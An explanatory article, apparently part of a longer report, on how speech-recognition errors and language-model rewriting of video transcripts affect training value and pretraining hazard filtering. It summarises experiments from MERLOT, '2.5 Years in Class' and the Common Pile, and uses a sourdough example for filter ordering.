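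To find out whether a defense works, the developer needs test transcripts chosen without the filter. *DETER* (2026), a study of suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining, used the same classifier to choose training data and to define some of its test data, and warns that both selections may miss the same material. A sourdough filter tested only on lessons it had already flagged would appear to miss nothing. For a better test set, people could search for sourdough videos by title and channel, watch them, and label them without seeing the filter's scores.

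## What language models learn from raw and cleaned transcripts

The clearest training experiments come from research on models that process pictures along with text. Those models learned a good deal from transcribed narration, and more when another language model had cleaned it up first. Because the training and the tests both involved pictures, the results are only indirect evidence about models trained on text alone.

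### Rewriting captions as written English

Zellers and colleagues built their video collection to train MERLOT, a model that learns from video frames and speech. They expected YouTube's automatic captions to cause problems because the captions had no punctuation or capitals, the recognizer sometimes replaced a rare word with one that sounded similar, and some captions were failed machine translations. They also worried that a model trained on spoken language might do worse on tests written in ordinary prose.

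They therefore had a language model rewrite the captions. They chose Grover, which had learned only from news articles, and taught it to clean captions by damaging news articles in three ways:

- They put the text in lower case and removed the punctuation.
- They replaced 1 percent of the words. A quarter of the replacements were words with the same pronunciation, and the rest were random tokens.
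- They inserted a filler such as "umm" before 1 percent of the words.

Grover then learned to reproduce the original article from the damaged one. In a text as long as the 1,200-word bread lesson, the damage would include about 12 replaced words, only three of them sound-alikes. Real captions have many more errors, about 14.5 percent in the lecture study by Rai and colleagues. The training covered exact sound-alikes such as "doe" for "dough", but not looser confusions such as "van" for "levain". Grover probably became much better at restoring punctuation than technical terms.

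The team fed each transcript to Grover in groups of 512 tokens and dropped the whole video if any group had a perplexity above 200. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 200 means the model was as uncertain as if each token were drawn from 200 equally likely ones. Ordinary prose has a far lower perplexity, so the cutoff removed only very poor transcripts.

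To measure the benefit of cleaning, Zellers and colleagues trained one version of MERLOT on the raw captions and tested it on Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a set of questions about pictures, such as what the people in them will do next. Accuracy fell from 75.2 to 72.8 percent. It also fell by 2.4 points when they kept the cleaned captions but cut the collection to the size of HowTo100M, about a fifth of the videos. On this test, cleaning the text improved accuracy about as much as collecting five times as many videos. The result doesn't separate the effect of punctuation from that of repaired words.

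Another experiment shows how much MERLOT learned from speech. The part of the model that processes images starts untrained and learns partly by matching each frame to the words spoken around it. Without the matching task, accuracy fell to 57.5 percent. Narration carries information that a model can use, although a text-only model would have to use it differently.

MERLOT scored 66.3 percent when trained only on how-to videos from HowTo100M and 72.8 percent when trained on the same number of more varied videos. Many of the test questions are about people and their intentions, so the lower score doesn't mean that models learn procedures poorly from how-to narration.

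### A textbook made from lessons

*2.5 Years in Class* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University and Alibaba, describes a training set made entirely from instructional videos. The team had GPT-4o list 3,915 topics in school mathematics, science, engineering and computing, then searched YouTube for each one. They used a language model to exclude irrelevant, pornographic or illegal videos based on their titles, descriptions and comments. This left about 160,000 videos, which they transcribed with Whisper large-v3.

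Two other language models then checked whether each transcript matched the topic, whether it contained knowledge or mostly filler, and whether Whisper had made obvious errors or repeated text. The team removed a video if both models rejected it. This step and some simple rules on language and length removed 53 percent of the videos and left 75,000. None of the criteria covers hazardous knowledge, though the check for illegal content might catch a little of it.

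The team then had another model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, rewrite the transcripts to make them more fluent without changing the meaning. They argued that training directly on raw speech could damage a model's command of language, because teachers use short, incomplete sentences and many meaningless connecting words.

They tested this by continuing to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They compared their textbook with two collections of illustrated web pages, MMC4 and OBELICS, using the same number of samples from each. The scores below are averages over seven tests, with one worked example in each prompt.

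| Training data | Perplexity of the text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook with rewritten narration and on-screen text | 13.92 | 31.1% |
| The same with raw narration | 16.86 | 26.2% |
| The same with rewritten narration but no on-screen text | 12.7 | 28.8% |
| OBELICS web pages | 11.27 | 22.8% |
| MMC4 web pages (core subset) | 12.56 | 20.7% |

Raw narration lowered the score by 4.9 points, about twice the loss in MERLOT, though the tests are too different for a close comparison. The team links the loss to the higher perplexity of raw speech, but perplexity predicts the scores in the other rows poorly. OBELICS has the most predictable text but the second-lowest score, and removing the on-screen text lowered both the perplexity and the score.

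Some of the gain could come from the rewriter itself. Qwen2-72B is about ten times the size of the model being trained and has already learned school physics. While tidying a sentence, it could also correct a formula that Whisper had garbled or complete an explanation that the teacher left unfinished, in which case the smaller model would be learning partly from Qwen.

Even with raw narration, the textbook produced a higher average score than either collection of web pages. Its 3.4-point lead over OBELICS could come entirely from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science test on which the OBELICS model scored only 2.8 percent. That is far below guessing, so the model probably failed to answer in the expected form. The model trained on the full textbook scored 29.4 percent on the same test, and that gap alone adds 3.8 points to the difference between their averages. The experiment shows that raw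 transcripts are usable, but not that they are better than web pages.

Some of what the model learned remained after further training. After both models were trained to follow instructions, the textbook model scored 28.7 percent on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, and the OBELICS model scored 25.6 percent. A model trained on neither collection scored 23.2 percent.

Cleaner text may not help in every use. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), a study of turning recorded speech into question-answering material, found that the quality of the corpus improved but its usefulness for retrieval, or finding the right passage for a question, did not. Retrieval is a different task from training, but the result is still a reason not to judge a rewriting step by how well the text reads.

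### The Common Pile's single pass

The Common Pile comes closest to a text-only test. Kandpal and colleagues did not rewrite its transcripts, and their policy was to avoid text generated by language models because its license status is unclear. Models trained on the corpus were therefore trained on Whisper's own output.

In preparation, Kandpal and colleagues trained a small model on each of several sources for 28 billion tokens and gave more weight to the sources whose models scored well. They did this only for sources large enough to be repeated fewer than four times. The YouTube part has 4.7 billion tokens and would have needed six repetitions, so it apparently had no model of its own. An appendix does refer to a model for every source, but the paper reports no scores for any of them.

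The team made only one pass over the transcripts, which is harder to explain. They assumed their smaller sources were of high quality, and they made six passes over a set of scientific papers only slightly larger than the YouTube part. The old books from Project Gutenberg also got only one pass. The team seems to have thought less of the transcripts than of most small sources, but gives no reason.

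The final stage of training, a "cool-down" on 37.7 billion tokens, left out the transcripts but included textbooks, web pages and recipes from Foodista. A model trained this way sees spoken cooking instructions only earlier in training, but sees written ones again at the end, when developers usually include the text they most want it to learn from.

Two of the extra training runs used different amounts of transcript text. One kept the same data mix throughout. The other used that mix only for the middle third of training, so it included about a third as many transcript tokens. The first run averaged 53.8 percent and the second 53.5 percent. On PIQA, which tests knowledge of how to carry out everyday physical tasks, they scored 70.4 and 70.5 percent. Using fewer transcripts did no visible harm, but the second run also changed the amounts of nearly every other source and began mostly with patents,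 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transcripts.

The gap between corpora is larger on PIQA, where small models trained on the Common Pile mix scored 65.8 percent and those trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, scored 73.4 percent. This is consistent with the shortage of tutorials and writing about hobbies that Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge. The transcripts did not close the gap, perhaps because few of them teach a practical task or because they made up too small a share of the mix.

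### The argument that noise protects

If the recognizer garbles a term so badly that the filter misses it, the model trains on the same garbled term and might learn nothing useful from it. None of the training experiments tested this, so the case for and against it rests mostly on reasoning.

The argument is strongest for very poor transcripts. If most of the words are wrong, the text may be useless for both filtering and training. The argument is much weaker for a good transcript with a few misspelled terms, because filtering and learning depend on different words. A blocklist has to match terms such as "levain" and "banneton", but the steps, amounts and times needed to bake the loaf are mostly in ordinary words that recognizers transcribe well. For example, "Leave it on the counter until tomorrow morning" is still clear if "levain" has been transcribed as "van" elsewhere in the text.

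A filter that requires two listed terms can also miss a document that still contains one of them. Let *n* again be the number of listed terms in a lesson and *e* the chance of losing each, with independent losses. Among the lessons that escape the filter, the share that still contain one correct term is

$$\frac{n(1-e)}{e+n(1-e)}$$

With two terms and a 20 percent chance of losing each, 89 percent of the lessons that this filter misses would still name part of their subject correctly. Even with a 45 percent chance, 71 percent would.

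A model can also use the rest of the transcript to guess a missing word. When Zellers and colleagues trained MERLOT to fill in randomly hidden words, they noticed that speakers ramble and often name important objects several times, so hiding one mention of an object left others in view. They suspected that the model was using the surrounding text instead of the picture, so they chose half of the hidden words from those that received the most attention in their language encoder. This did not improve accuracy when the model received 32 tokens of speech at a time, but added about a point when it received 128. The result fits their suspicion that a longer stretch of transcript makes missing words easier to guess, though the experiment tested hidden words rather than misheard ones.

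Repetition across videos could help in the same way. Suppose the recognizer spells the part's name correctly in six of the ten radio-repair videos and gets it wrong in a different way in each of the other four. The model is then likely to learn the correct name because it is the most common one. If the recognizer makes the same mistake in all ten, the model may learn the repair under the wrong name. A user who asks about the part by its real name might then get no useful answer. That is some protection, but a single correctly spelled document could undo it by linking the two names.

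Cleaner copies are less likely to be available for hazardous subjects, because a filter that works well on written text has already removed the articles that would help the model understand the garbled transcripts. Noise in the transcripts may therefore offer the most protection where the written sources are gone. The protection is incomplete, because filters deliberately leave related harmless text in the corpus. A filter for sourdough would keep general books on bread and yeast, which would help a model make sense of a lesson about feeding a "van" with flour and water.

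Errors in numbers protect in a different way, by making a lesson less reliable whether or not a filter catches the lesson. If "forty minutes" becomes "fourteen", the model learns a wrong instruction, but the filter is unaffected because it doesn't depend on the number. However, several correct videos could outweigh one wrong value.

A direct test would train two small models on the same harmless lessons, one on human transcripts and the other on recognizer output. Asking both models about the steps would show how much the recognizer's errors reduced what the second model learned. Testing on lessons that a filter had missed would be particularly useful, since those are the lessons where the errors are supposed to offer protection.

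### What only the picture shows

Narration can leave out information that is visible in the video, and a speech recognizer cannot recover it. A person teaching soldering might say, "Put the tip right there, wait until this goes shiny, then take that away." Even if every word were transcribed correctly, a reader would not know what to heat or what to remove. Zellers and colleagues found that the words spoken during a segment are often not enough to describe the frame or even to identify its main objects, so they gave their text encoder the whole transcript.

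The rest of the transcript can often supply the names, because the speaker has probably mentioned the iron and the solder earlier. It is less likely to supply a position, a color or the amount on the spoon, and a text-only rewriter can't recover these. The rewriter might turn the soldering sentence into "touch the tip to the joint and wait until the solder melts", a reasonable guess based on general soldering practice. For an unusual procedure, the rewriter could guess wrong and produce an instruction worded just as confidently.

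The material missing from transcripts of classroom videos is often text on the screen that the teacher doesn't read aloud. *2.5 Years in Class* used a separate model to read slides, formulas and labels from the video frames. This produced about 500 million tokens, nearly twice the 259 million from the narration, and leaving out this text lowered the average score by 2.3 points.

Many teachers say each step aloud. In one lesson in the textbook, the narration of an acceleration problem gives the starting speed, the final speed, the time, the division and the units, so a reader could follow the calculation without the video. Text-only training therefore probably loses more from hands-on demonstrations than from lectures, although demonstrations are closer to what people usually mean by a how-to video.

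Video models can learn from words and pictures together. *LiveCC* (2025) trains a model on video at two frames per second and has it predict the words spoken after every two frames. When the speaker says "this", the model has just received a picture of what the word refers to. Developers therefore can't rely on missing pictures to limit what such a model learns.

### Why the order of rewriting and filtering matters

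Rewriting transcripts weakens whatever protection their noise provides. A good rewriter may replace "van" with "levain", remove digressions and present the lesson as a recipe. These changes make the text easier to learn from. They should also make it easier to filter, since blocklists need correct spellings and most hazard classifiers were trained on formal writing, but this helps only if the developer runs a filter after the rewriting.

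Suppose a collection contains 1,000 sourdough lessons, and a filter detects 60 percent of them in raw form and 90 percent after rewriting. These rates are invented, but a filter will detect more lessons whenever rewriting makes them easier to recognize.

| When the filter runs | Sourdough lessons left in the corpus |
|---|---|
| Only before rewriting | 400 |
| Only after rewriting | 100 |
| Before and after | About 40 to 100 |

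If the filter runs only before the rewriting, it is applied to the worst version of each lesson, and the rewriter then improves the 400 lessons the filter missed. The developer may be worse off than without rewriting, because those lessons would otherwise have stayed in the corpus in a form that was harder to learn from. With two passes, the number left depends on how many lessons both passes miss. It would be 40 if the misses were independent and 100 if the first pass also missed every lesson that the second pass missed.

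A quality filter may need to run before rewriting, because a rewriter can turn a garbled transcript into fluent text that hides the transcription errors. *2.5 Years in Class* checks for these errors before rewriting. A developer who copied this order and added a hazard filter at the same point would mistakenly check the transcript for hazards instead of the rewritten text.

If the hazard filter runs only after rewriting, it might miss a passage because the rewriter has replaced a specialist term with a simpler one that isn't on the blocklist. The rewriter might also misunderstand a misspelled term and write a sensible passage about something else. To limit this kind of error when refining web pages for further training, *BYOL* (2026) used GPT-5-mini for English but the larger GPT-5 for languages such as Chichewa and Māori, on the view that mistakes in those languages were more likely to carry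 over into the trained model. Rare technical vocabulary may need similar care.

Filtering both versions and removing a lesson if either one fails is safer, though it will remove more harmless lessons. The second pass should take little compute compared with having a large language model rewrite every transcript. The rewriting model could also label each lesson's subject, much as the textbook team had language models judge whether a transcript matched its topic. It may recognize a sourdough lesson even when the speech recognizer has misspelled every term on the list.
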